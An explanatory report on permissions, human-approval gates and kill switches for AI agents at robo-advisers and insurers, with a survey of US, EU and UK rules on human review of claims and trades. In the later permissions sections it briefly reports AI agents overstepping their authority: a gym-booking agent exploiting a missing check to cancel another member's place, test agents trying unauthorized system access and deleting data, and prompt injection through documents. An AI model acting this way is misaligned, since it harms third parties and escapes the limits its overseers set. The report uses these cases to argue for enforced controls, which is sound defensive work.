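# Permissions, human approval and kill switches for AI agents in robo-advice and insurance claims

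## What the agents do, and the controls placed on them

An AI agent is an AI model that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling software tools. Financial firms have begun to use agents for work that ends in a transaction, such as trading securities in customers' accounts or handling an insurance claim from the first report of damage to payment or refusal. The investment work grew out of robo-advice, in which software recommends or manages a customer's investments with little or no human advice. The claims work grew out of the programs insurers have long used to record and route claims. A mistake in either can cost a customer money, and some mistakes are hard to reverse. Firms therefore use permissions to limit what an agent can do, approval gates to make certain actions wait for a person's approval, and kill switches to end its activity.

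The worked examples from here on use two invented firms. One is an online adviser that manages 100,000 accounts averaging $50,000, or $5 billion in total. The other is a property insurer that receives 2,000 claims a day and pays an average of $1,500 per claim, or about $3 million on a day when it pays every claim. Real firms vary widely, but round figures make it easier to see how fast a fault becomes expensive and how much staff time a human-approval rule would take.

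### One rebalance and one claim

A customer with an average account at the adviser has chosen a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds. After a good year for shares, the account holds $33,000 in a share fund and $17,000 in a bond fund, a split of 66 to 34. An agent reads the holdings, the cash balance and any orders already waiting. It compares them with the target, finds $3,000 too much in shares, and proposes to sell that amount of the share fund and buy the same amount of the bond fund. At this stage the adviser could discard the proposal without leaving the customer worse off.

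After sending an order, the adviser can cancel it only until it executes. The customer is then bound to the trade at that price. Cash and securities change hands at settlement, one business day later for most US securities, but in practice the only remedy after execution is an opposite trade at the new market price. In a taxable account, the original sale may also leave the customer with a tax bill.

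Suppose a pipe bursts in a policyholder's kitchen. The policyholder sends the insurer a message, some photographs and a plumber's invoice, which insurers together call the first notice of loss. An agent opens a file and extracts the date, address and cause. It checks the cause against the policy, since many policies cover a sudden burst but exclude a slow leak. It puts the repair at $2,000 and subtracts a $500 deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears, which leaves $1,500. It looks for signs of fraud, such as a photograph that already appeared in another claim. Finally, it pays or denies the claim. A denial or a reduced payment is called an adverse decision.

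| Step | Does it change money or rights? |
|---|---|
| **Rebalance** | |
| Read the account | No |
| Compare with the target | No |
| Propose orders | No |
| Send orders | Yes: execution binds the customer to a trade |
| Settle | Yes: cash and securities change hands |
| **Claim** | |
| First notice | Rarely, though a wrong date or cause carries through to every later step |
| Coverage check | Not until the insurer acts on the result |
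| Damage estimate | Not until the insurer acts on the result |
| Fraud check | Sometimes: a flag can hold up a valid claim |
| Pay or deny | Yes: money leaves, or the customer loses a payment the policy may owe |

A claim is harder to control than a rebalance. The steps that matter in a rebalance come at the end and have a clear form, an order for a certain amount of a fund. In a claim, the final step may look normal even though the agent made an error two steps earlier. A person who sees only "deny, excluded cause" cannot tell that the agent misread a sudden burst as a slow leak.

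### How an agent differs from the older software

A rule-based robo-adviser scores a questionnaire, assigns one of a few model portfolios, and checks on a schedule whether the account has drifted from it by more than a set amount, such as five percentage points. A formula then calculates the orders. Programmers wrote every rule in advance, so the same inputs always produce the same orders. Rule-based claims software similarly sorts claims by the codes and amounts in a form, and a person has to read any letter from the customer. Insurers have historically relied on such systems, but AI is now gradually replacing or supplementing them, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities.

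An agent starts from a goal. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes a system that breaks the goal into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, observes the results and revises its approach. The model writes a tool call, which is one request to another system, such as an order to sell $3,000 of a named fund in a named account. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and returns the result as text. The model reads that text and writes its next request, and this loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. The model can act on the outside world only through tool calls, so a firm can refuse, delay or record an action when the software receives the call.

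*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's note for the US brokerage regulator FINRA, describes agents as acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". This is slightly overstated, because a firm can impose as many fixed rules on an agent as it likes, although nobody specifies in advance the steps the agent takes within those rules.

The freedom is useful when, for example, a customer writes that she is buying a house in March and will need $20,000 in cash. A rule-based robo-adviser has no field for that sentence, whereas an agent can read it and propose to raise the cash first. But an agent can also misread the sentence, and longer tasks give it more chances to make mistakes. The Financial Stability Board warned that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them.

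An agent may also change after the firm has tested it. In its final guidance of October 2026, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB said that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A fixed program keeps applying the same rules until someone edits it, but an agent that gains access to the payment system after testing needs to be tested again.

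An agent's mandate is the written authority that a customer or firm gives it, including its purposes and limits. The mandate for the account above might be to keep the portfolio within five points of 60/40, use only funds on the approved list and never withdraw cash. A human employee would fill the gaps in these instructions with common sense, but agents lack tacit knowledge, as Ruppert notes. The June draft had suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance dropped the idea, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported, and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A mandate therefore has to spell out things that a manager would not think to tell a colleague.

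The available controls also depend on who runs the agent. When the adviser or insurer runs it, the firm chooses the model, writes the instructions, grants access and can switch the agent off. This is true even when the model comes from a supplier, as it often does. Of the financial firms surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% had workflows built on outside models. Here, a third-party agent is one that the customer brings from another company and connects to an account, which some brokers now support. The broker may not know which model the agent uses or what the customer has told it. The broker can limit or withdraw the agent's access to the account but cannot stop the agent from running.

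### How many firms use agents

In June 2026, a Reuters story on TechCentral (2026) reported that 52% of financial-sector respondents had "active agentic adoption". The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It includes the 29% of respondents that were still piloting agents, as well as the 23% at a more mature stage. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's own announcement, described the same 52% as "already experimenting", which is more accurate for the firms running pilots but understates adoption at the more mature firms.

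The survey results also need some care because firms volunteered, many through partner networks and LinkedIn, and rated their own progress. The researchers acknowledge that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Financial technology companies made up 203 of the 352 firms, and they reported more agent use than traditional institutions (57% versus 45%).

The figure is very weak evidence about trades and claims, because it covers agents anywhere in a firm, including software development and back-office work. Only 82 respondents were piloting or using AI of any kind in claims management, and 93 in financial advice. So fewer than a quarter of the sample could have had an agent handling claims at the time, although most of the sample does not sell insurance.

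Ruppert lists trade execution agents among the types that brokers are beginning to explore, and places agents in general at the stage of "early practical deployment". In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board found that firms were using AI to support robo-advice, including rebalancing, but saw little evidence of generative AI trading entirely by itself. In claims, PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* describes a Swiss Re tool, in use since mid-2024, that sorts and scans documents as soon as a first notice of loss arrives. Swiss Re handles more than 40,000 corporate claims a year, and its staff still make the decisions. Allianz Partners cut processing from days to minutes, also with human oversight. The same article cites a survey by US state insurance regulators in which 70% of home insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, so the figure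 can include insurers that have not started using it.

### What each control does

Permissions determine which tool calls can succeed. The adviser might let its agent read accounts and trade a dozen approved funds, but give it no tool for withdrawals. The agent then cannot wire cash out of an account, even if it misreads an instruction or a fraudster deceives it. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Permissions should match the mandate, which states what the agent may do, but software outside the model enforces the permissions whether or not the agent has understood the mandate.

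An approval gate is a point where an action waits until a named person accepts or refuses it. The insurer might let its agent pay small claims without approval but require a claims handler to approve every denial. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value. CNA reported that, under the final guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

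A kill switch halts an agent or removes some or all of its power to act. The insurer could, for example, withdraw its agent's access to payments but let it keep opening files. The Financial Stability Board uses the term for both a complete shutdown, like those firms use for algorithmic trading, and a gradual return of the work to people.

Each of these controls, even the strongest, leaves a gap that the others have to cover. Permissions can't separate a good action from a bad one of the same type and size. A $1,500 payment on a valid claim and one on an invalid claim are the same tool call with a different claim number. At the adviser, a faulty price feed could make every account look like the one above, with $3,000 too much in shares. If the agent corrected all 100,000 accounts, it would sell $300 million of the share fund, and every order would be within its limits.

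A gate could catch either error, if the reviewer noticed it. But reviews take a lot of staff time. If the insurer sent all 2,000 daily claims to a reviewer for five minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. A gate also depends on permissions that stop the agent from bypassing it. An agent with a second route into the payment system, perhaps through a login that someone forgot to remove, can pay a claim without going through the gate. And a reviewer who sees one reasonable order at a time may be unable to tell that there are 99,999 more like it.

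A kill switch is meant to stop that sort of run, but it works only after a person or monitoring software has detected the problem. Suppose the insurer's agent pays every claim, spread evenly over 24 hours. That comes to about 83 payments and $125,000 an hour. If a fault makes all of those payments wrong and the insurer takes four hours to spot it, $500,000 has already been paid out, and the switch can't recover it. The switch may also fail to stop the last few payments if they are in-flight actions, meaning already sent but not yet complete. Meanwhile, 2,000 new claims still arrive each day, most of them from people with real damage to repair, and somebody has to handle them while the agent is off.

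## What the law requires a person to decide or supervise

The law requires human approval for some decisions, so a firm has to identify those before choosing where else to require it. The firm must follow statutes and regulations but can depart from guidance, although a regulator may ask why it did. Most US statutes on AI denials cover only health insurance, so property insurers have more freedom than headlines about those laws suggest. Online advisers have even more, because US law does not require a person to approve each rebalance.

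### Health claims in the United States

California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025 to health care service plans and to "disability insurers", a legal category that includes health insurers. It governs utilization review, in which an insurer decides before, during or after treatment whether that treatment is medically necessary. AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, as Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* explains. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that determination. A tool also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

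The requirement for a physician is older than the rule on AI. The California Assembly analysis of SB 1120 lists it under existing law, and the text published by the California Legislature says that "no individual" without the right licence may deny or modify a request. SB 1120 rules out an argument that insurers could otherwise have made, that software is exempt because it is not an individual. The ban covers only decisions against the patient, so software may still approve a request.

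Four more states passed laws in 2025: Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. The American Medical Association noted that legislatures had enacted only a small fraction of the year's bills on AI in health care. The four laws differ in ways that matter to a designer:

- Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, prohibits the use of an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". It still allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection.
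- Nebraska's LB 77 is looser. AI output may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and the insurer must disclose its use of AI to patients and providers.
- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a physician to carry out an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment" before a denial, as Fox News reported.
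- Maryland's HB 820 requires AI tools to take account of the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and opens them to state inspection. A second Maryland law, in force since June 2026, lets the insurance commissioner investigate a health insurer whose adverse decisions rise significantly, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Insurers must report each quarter how many such decisions they issued and whether they used AI.

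Suppose an agent drafts a denial and a physician signs it after thirty seconds. A Nebraska insurer could argue that AI was not the sole basis for the denial, because a physician also looked at the case. That argument would be much weaker in Arizona, where the physician has to form her own judgment. A Texas regulator could say the agent partly made the determination by drafting it. An insurer operating in all three states would be safest letting the agent collect records and approve requests, and having the physician decide any denial from the records themselves.

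Seven states followed in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027, and the one in Illinois a year later. Including states with earlier laws, such as Connecticut, the total is 13. Alabama's law is fairly typical. It bars insurers from using AI as the only decision-maker and requires them to disclose its use and ensure the result reflects the patient's own clinical circumstances, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

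PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that Indiana bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity. Downcoding means paying a claim under a cheaper billing code than the one the doctor submitted. Bills in Louisiana and New Hampshire failed.

A federal executive order issued in December 2025 seeks to pre-empt most state regulation of AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so insurers still have to comply with these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

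Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, to judge medical necessity from the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Federal rules also require a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review the case before a plan refuses care on medical grounds.

The federal Medicare agency, CMS, told plans in February 2024 that software could assist with coverage decisions, but that a plan would break the rules if its software decided from a large data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. For instance, a prediction of how long someone will need a nursing facility cannot by itself justify ending coverage. Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over this kind of prediction. CMS also proposed a separate rule on AI in late 2024 but left it out of the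 final package in April 2025.

### What is left for property claims

None of these requirements applies to the burst pipe claim, because whether a pipe burst suddenly or leaked slowly is not a question of medical necessity, and property insurers do not carry out utilization review.

Florida nearly changed that with HB 527, which would have covered most insurers in the state. *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a Florida House of Representatives staff analysis of the bill, does not list property insurance among the exceptions. Before an insurer could deny a claim or reduce a payment, a person with legal authority to adjust claims would have had to analyze the claim independently of any AI, check the accuracy of the AI's output, and conclude that the policy did not require payment. The insurer would also have had to record who decided, when and on what basis. AI could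 still have recommended a denial, and payments in full would not have needed review.

The Florida House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on March 5, 2026. It died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate, and the Senate's companion bill died the same day in the Banking and Insurance Committee. House staff had said in February that Florida's insurance code had no rules on insurers' use of AI, and the bills' failure left that unchanged.

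Requiring the handler to work "independently" would have been expensive. Suppose the property insurer denies or reduces 10% of its 2,000 daily claims, or 200 a day. If a handler spends five minutes checking the agent's reasoning on each, the work takes about 17 hours a day, or roughly two people. If the handler has to spend 30 minutes on each, reading the policy, photographs and invoice afresh, it takes 100 hours, or 12 to 13 people. A property insurer that expects Florida or another state to try again could keep the records described in the bill, which would cost little, and put off hiring until a law passes.

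Older law still applies in the meantime. Most states have an unfair claims practices statute, which typically prohibits an insurer from refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation and requires it to explain a denial promptly and accurately. These duties apply whether a clerk or an agent handles the file. Under the model act that many states follow, an insurer generally commits a violation if it breaks the rules in conscious disregard of them or often enough to show a general business practice. An agent that confuses leaks with bursts could reach that frequency within days, while a single clerk making the same mistake may never reach it. Many states also license the adjusters who investigate and settle claims, so an insurer has to check how much of that work it can give to software in each state.

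The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state insurance regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues it, as about half the states have done, and it mostly explains how existing law applies. It covers property insurers as well as health insurers. Each insurer should have a written program for governing AI, with controls that match the risk to consumers, and should judge that risk partly by how much people take part in the final decision. The bulletin lists no decisions that a person must make.

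The NAIC has since written an evaluation tool, which several states began piloting in 2026. Examiners use it to ask insurers where they use AI, how they govern that use, which systems are high-risk and what data those systems rely on. The tool adds no new requirement for human approval either, but an insurer that lets an agent deny claims alone should expect to explain why.

### Investment advice

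A US investment adviser, including a robo-adviser, owes its clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) divides this into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes understanding the client's objectives, giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking the best execution for trades and monitoring the account for as long as the relationship requires. The SEC also requires written compliance policies, an annual review of them and a chief compliance officer. A person therefore has to be accountable for the system, but nobody has to approve each order.

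An adviser may breach its duty of care even if every order the agent places is within its trading limits. For example, a customer might write that she needs $20,000 for a house in March, and the agent might overlook the message and keep her at 60% shares. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in advisers' and brokers' use of predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

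FINRA's rules place more specific obligations on brokerages. They do not bind a firm that is only an investment adviser, but they bind the broker that executes its trades. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. A registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must review the firm's transactions, but the firm may use a risk-based system to choose which to examine in detail. Rule 3260 is stricter. When a broker has discretion to trade in a customer's account, the firm or a designated person must approve each discretionary order "promptly in writing". This is the closest US law comes to a compulsory approval step for an agent's trades, but it may not stop a bad order because "promptly" allows approval after execution.

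FINRA has not written separate rules for agents. *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, states that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. The chapter warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their many steps can make an outcome hard to trace. It says firms "may" want to consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. Ruppert's later note on agents says it creates no new requirements. So a brokerage chooses where to require human approval, subject to the rules above, and must be able to defend that choice as reasonable supervision.

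In July 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review it had commissioned, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). The review describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. In the consultant role, the AI compares options and the person decides. An approver authorizes actions the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors results while the AI acts within agreed limits. At the online adviser, a person who signs off each rebalance would be an approver, and one who watches a dashboard of completed trades would be an observer.

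Mills found the existing framework sound, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of the business. No firm that responded argued for changing that accountability model, though many were working out how to comply with it as they automate. Mills thought full autonomy unlikely to fit well with current regulation, but he does not say which financial decisions belong to which role. His seven recommendations are not binding, and the FCA's board and executives will decide what to do with them.

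### Automated decisions under European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions of any kind about a person, so it can apply to a property claim. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a payment that may be due under a policy would normally have such an effect. A routine rebalance within an agreed mandate is harder to classify, because the customer has already chosen the target allocation and one trade usually has little effect.

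A firm may still automate the decision fully if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person gives explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An insurer relying on the contract exception could therefore let an agent deny a claim if a human would reconsider the denial on request. But the insurer would first have to show that full automation was necessary, and convenience alone is unlikely to be enough. The conditions are stricter for health data and other sensitive data.

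A firm can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, but only if that person has real influence over it. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that token involvement does not count.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to disclose more about the data behind it. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument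 would leave people without protection whenever one company did the scoring and another acted on it.

If the property insurer operated in the EU and its handlers refused nearly every claim to which an outside company gave a fraud score above 80, that company might itself be making decisions under Article 22, even though a handler signed each letter. The judgment applies less clearly when the insurer's own agent produces the score, because one firm is responsible for both steps. The insurer would still have to show that its handlers really decide. A record of how often they depart from the score would be useful evidence, though the court did not set a percentage.

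The UK loosened its version through legislation that took effect in early 2026. Firms may now make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances, as long as they tell the person and let them object and get human intervention. Tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every output.

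The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count. For insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover. That entry does not include claims handling, even for health insurance, and Annex III does not mention property insurance or robo-advice at all. An agent that handles property claims is therefore outside Article 14 unless it also has a listed use. A life insurer that uses one system both to price policies and to assess claims would find it harder to keep the claims work outside Article 14.

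The Act originally applied these duties to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to December 2, 2027, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

Insurance and investment rules fill some of the gap. In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion addressed to national supervisors on insurers' AI systems that are not high-risk. Based on its reading of existing insurance law, EIOPA expects human oversight in proportion to the risk. EU investment rules make the firm responsible for assessing whether advice or portfolio management suits the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility.

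### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The international guidance is more specific about agents than most of the binding law, though firms don't have to follow it. In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board described six common forms of human oversight. Under "human-in-the-loop", a person approves every decision. Under "AI-in-the-loop", AI helps people monitor, for example by sending them alerts. Under "human-on-the-loop", a person steps in periodically or when needed, such as when the AI's confidence is low. Under "human-in-command", people set the limits and decide how much autonomy to allow. The Board aimed this form at highly autonomous systems such as agents. The other two forms are the kill switch and "contestability", which gives the customer a way to appeal.

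A firm can combine these forms of oversight. The property insurer might have a handler approve each denial, have software alert a supervisor when denials rise, and let every policyholder appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. The draft's example of human-in-the-loop was the approval of a health insurance claim. US state laws instead require human approval of denials, which takes much less staff time and protects patients where the harm is greater. The insurer would then need another control for wrong payments.

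According to the draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Firms should reward the quality of reviews and investigate when reviewers approve all of an agent's recommendations. The people who built a system should not be the ones who monitor it after launch. For agents that move customers' money, the draft suggested keeping an audit trail and restricting direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the transaction.

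The board published its final text on October 15, 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it kept 12 practices, which it described as voluntary. Four cover governing AI across the organization, and eight cover managing it from selection to retirement. The revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer's testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

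The final text is firmer than the draft on human approval. CNA reported that more intensive oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses. The final text also bases the triggers for approval on risk, a broader test than the transaction value used in the draft. Denying a $1,500 claim to a family without a working kitchen could do more harm than wrongly paying a $3,000 claim, but a threshold based on payments would require approval only for the payment.

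The board dropped the "synthetic employees" idea, along with its advice that firms adapt their human resources processes to agents. The warning that replaced it, about agents misinterpreting their goals, is a good reason to write the triggers as fixed rules in software outside the model. Telling an agent to ask when unsure, as a manager might tell a new employee, may not work because an agent that has misread its goal may not be unsure.

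Supervisors may still draw on the practices. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a note on the draft, the law firm Skadden expected the practices to influence supervision in many countries and advised firms to compare their own governance with them.

### Required human role by decision and place

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Decision | Place | Required human role | Source and status |
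|---|---|---|---|
| Deny, delay or modify care as not medically necessary | California | A licensed physician or competent professional decides | SB 1120, binding |
| Find care not medically necessary | Texas | A person decides; AI may give administrative support | SB 815, binding |
| Deny a health claim on medical grounds | Arizona | A physician reviews the case and uses independent judgment | HB 2175, binding |
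| Deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis | LB 77, binding |
| Refuse care on medical grounds | Medicare Advantage plans | A professional with suitable expertise reviews before the refusal | Federal regulations, binding |
| Deny or reduce a property claim | Florida | No AI-specific role; HB 527 would have required an independent human decision | Bill died in March 2026 |
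| Deny or reduce a property claim | States that issued the NAIC bulletin | None specified; the insurer sets controls to match the risk | NAIC model bulletin, guidance on existing law |
| Rebalance an advisory account | United States | No approval per trade; the adviser remains responsible | Investment Advisers Act, binding |
| Place a discretionary order at a brokerage | United States | The firm or a designated person approves promptly in writing, possibly after execution | FINRA Rule 3260, binding |
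| Make a fully automated decision with significant effects | European Union | Only under an exception, usually with human intervention on request | GDPR Article 22, binding |
| Price life or health insurance for an individual | European Union | Trained people can override and stop the system | AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 under the agreed delay |
| Let an agent take a higher-risk action | International | A person approves when a risk-based trigger applies | Financial Stability Board's final text, voluntary |

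## Setting an agent's permissions, layer by layer

US law allows the online adviser to let an agent trade without approval for each order, and it gives the property insurer almost as much freedom to let one handle claims. Both firms therefore have to set most of the limits themselves, and to do that sensibly, they first need to know everything their agents can do.

### An inventory of actions

The inventory should list actions, not tools, because one tool often covers several actions. A tool called "update customer record" might change a phone number or the bank account that receives the customer's money. If the agent only needs to correct phone numbers, the firm should split the tool in two and give the agent only the part it needs.

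For each action, the firm asks how much money is at stake, whether it could reverse the action, what the action does to the customer, and how soon anyone would notice an error. The table rates ten actions, using the $50,000 account and the $1,500 burst pipe claim.

| Action | Money at stake | Can the firm reverse it? | Effect of an error on the customer | When an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
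| **Adviser** | | | | |
| Read a balance | None | Not if the data reaches the wrong person | Loss of privacy | Possibly never |
| Propose a rebalance | None | Yes, by discarding the proposal | None | Before the order, if anything checks it |
| Sell $3,000 of a share fund | $3,000 | Only by an opposite trade at a new price | Possible loss and tax bill | The same day, if the firm compares trades with targets |
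| Change the 60/40 target | $50,000 | The setting, but not the trades that followed | The wrong level of risk, perhaps for years | Often not until markets fall |
| Send cash to the customer's bank | Up to $50,000 | Only if the customer sends it back | Missed returns, possible tax bill | Within days |
| **Insurer** | | | | |
| Open a claim file | None | Yes | A delay | When a later step uses the wrong detail |
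| Set the repair estimate | The size of the error | Yes, until payment | Too little money for the repair | When the repair bill arrives |
| Pay $1,500 | $1,500 | Only by asking for the money back | A demand for repayment | Possibly never, if the payment was too high |
| Deny the claim | $1,500 | Yes, but not the delay | A kitchen the family can't afford to repair | Only if the customer disputes it |
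| **Either firm** | | | | |
| Change bank details | Every later payment | Yes, until a payment leaves | Loss of the money | When the customer misses a payment |

A firm should rate a change of bank details by the largest payment that could follow, because the change determines where the next payment goes. The change moves no money by itself, so a firm that rated actions only by the amount they move would give it the same rating as reading a balance.

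The last column also separates actions that look alike. A policyholder underpaid by $500 will probably complain, but one overpaid by the same amount may say nothing. The insurer can't rely on customers to report overpayments, so it needs a limit on them even though each one is small.

### The five layers

A tool call should take effect only if all five layers of permission allow it: the agent's identity, its credentials, the customer's mandate, the firm's policy and the limits for the session.

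An identity is a name in the firm's systems that belongs only to this agent. Docker, which sells tools for building and running software, says most agents today have none. They log in with an existing user's credentials, inherit that user's permissions, and leave records under that user's name. Suppose the insurer's agent logs in as a senior handler who can approve payments of $25,000. The agent can then approve them too, and an investigator who finds a bad payment will struggle to tell whether the agent or the handler approved it. The insurer also can't lock out the agent without locking out the handler.

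A credential is the key or token that proves an agent's identity to another system. It should follow least privilege and expire soon after the task ends. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking standards body, uses a signed token with a stated scope, which the issuer can revoke at any time. For one rebalance, the adviser might issue a token that lets the agent read a single account and place orders in approved funds for 15 minutes. The withdrawal system would not accept this token.

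This layer works only if the receiving system checks the token properly. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third, and it could not undo the cancellation. A human member would have been unlikely to look for that gap. A broker has a similar gap if only its app enforces the order limit and its servers accept a larger order sent directly.

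The next layer is the customer's mandate. Software can check the 60/40 mandate from the earlier example if the firm has stored it as data (a target, a list of funds, a yes or no for withdrawals) and not only as text. The firm can store "don't sell the fund my father left me" as a blocked fund, but it needs to talk to the customer before it can turn "be a bit careful this year" into data.

The firm's policy applies to every customer, and no customer can loosen it. It might prohibit any order based on an old price, or allow only a claims handler to deny a claim. A session is one run of the agent on one task, and its limits are the tightest. A session for selling $3,000 of one fund and buying $3,000 of another needs no authority to do anything else.

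Because every layer must allow a sale, the smallest limit on the amount applies. Suppose the customer's mandate allows sales of up to $10,000 a day, the firm's policy allows $5,000 and the session allows $3,500, which leaves some room for price changes. The agent can sell up to $3,500. If the fund is not on the approved list, the agent cannot sell any of it, regardless of these limits.

The same logic applies when an employee uses the agent on a customer's behalf. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a bank agent that helps a service representative with customers' transactions. The agent can take an action only if the customer authorized it, the representative is allowed to take it and the task requires it. While serving one customer, the agent can't access another customer's account, even though the representative could, because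 the second customer isn't part of the chain of authorization.

A layer can also be unavailable, for instance when the database of mandates is down. BIAN's protocol then blocks the action, which engineers call failing closed. Delaying a routine rebalance by a day does almost no harm. But an outage of a few hours at the insurer leaves people waiting for repair money, so the insurer needs staff who can pay urgent claims by another route. Allowing every action during an outage would be worse, because it would give an attacker a reason to cause one.

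The layers add less protection if one person maintains them all. An administrator who enters an extra zero in a shared settings file could raise the firm's limit and every session limit at once.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a permission

If a firm sets a payment limit only by writing "never pay more than $1,000" in the agent's instructions, larger payments become less likely, but the payment system will still accept them. The limit then depends on the model following the instruction each time.

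That reading can change for trivial reasons. *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board by DX Research Group, which has run crypto trading agents, reports tests the company ran before a launch. Moving an unchanged statement about fees earlier in the agent's input raised the share of cases in which the agent cited the fee from 3% to 74%. In another test, agents treated their own earlier reasoning as precedent and invented rules about when to sell. Changes to the input cut the rate of invented rules from 57% to 3%. Better instructions clearly help, but an insurer with a 3% failure rate would still mishandle 60 of its 2,000 claims a day, while a fixed limit in the payment system has no such failure rate.

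Instructions can also disappear. When a conversation grows too long for the model, many agent frameworks replace the older part with a summary (compaction). VelvetShark, a maintainer of the agent framework OpenClaw, warns that rules typed into the chat may be lost this way and recommends keeping lasting rules in files. Even then, the maintainer says, "Prompts aren't enforcement". An outsider can put instructions in a document the agent reads (prompt injection), and the model may follow those instead. Agents sometimes exceed their authority without any outside interference. SC Media's column cites 19 unauthorized actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs by the UK's AI Security Institute.

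So text can't grant a permission either. If the customer buying a house writes "you have my permission to wire $20,000 to the seller", the agent may pass on the request, but the software should check the stored mandate, which still forbids withdrawals. To change the mandate, the customer has to go through a channel the agent can't use. DX Research Group's general rule is that an agent should never be able to expand its own permissions through the text it generates.

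Circle, which issues digital currencies and provides wallets for agents, applies a version of this rule. Anyone who changes a wallet's spending limits has to enter a second one-time code sent by email. This precaution is sensible, but it would be weak for a customer whose agent also reads her email.

Writing the limits into the prompt is still worthwhile. An agent that isn't told about the $1,000 cap will keep proposing payments above it, and each refusal wastes time or sends a person another case to review.

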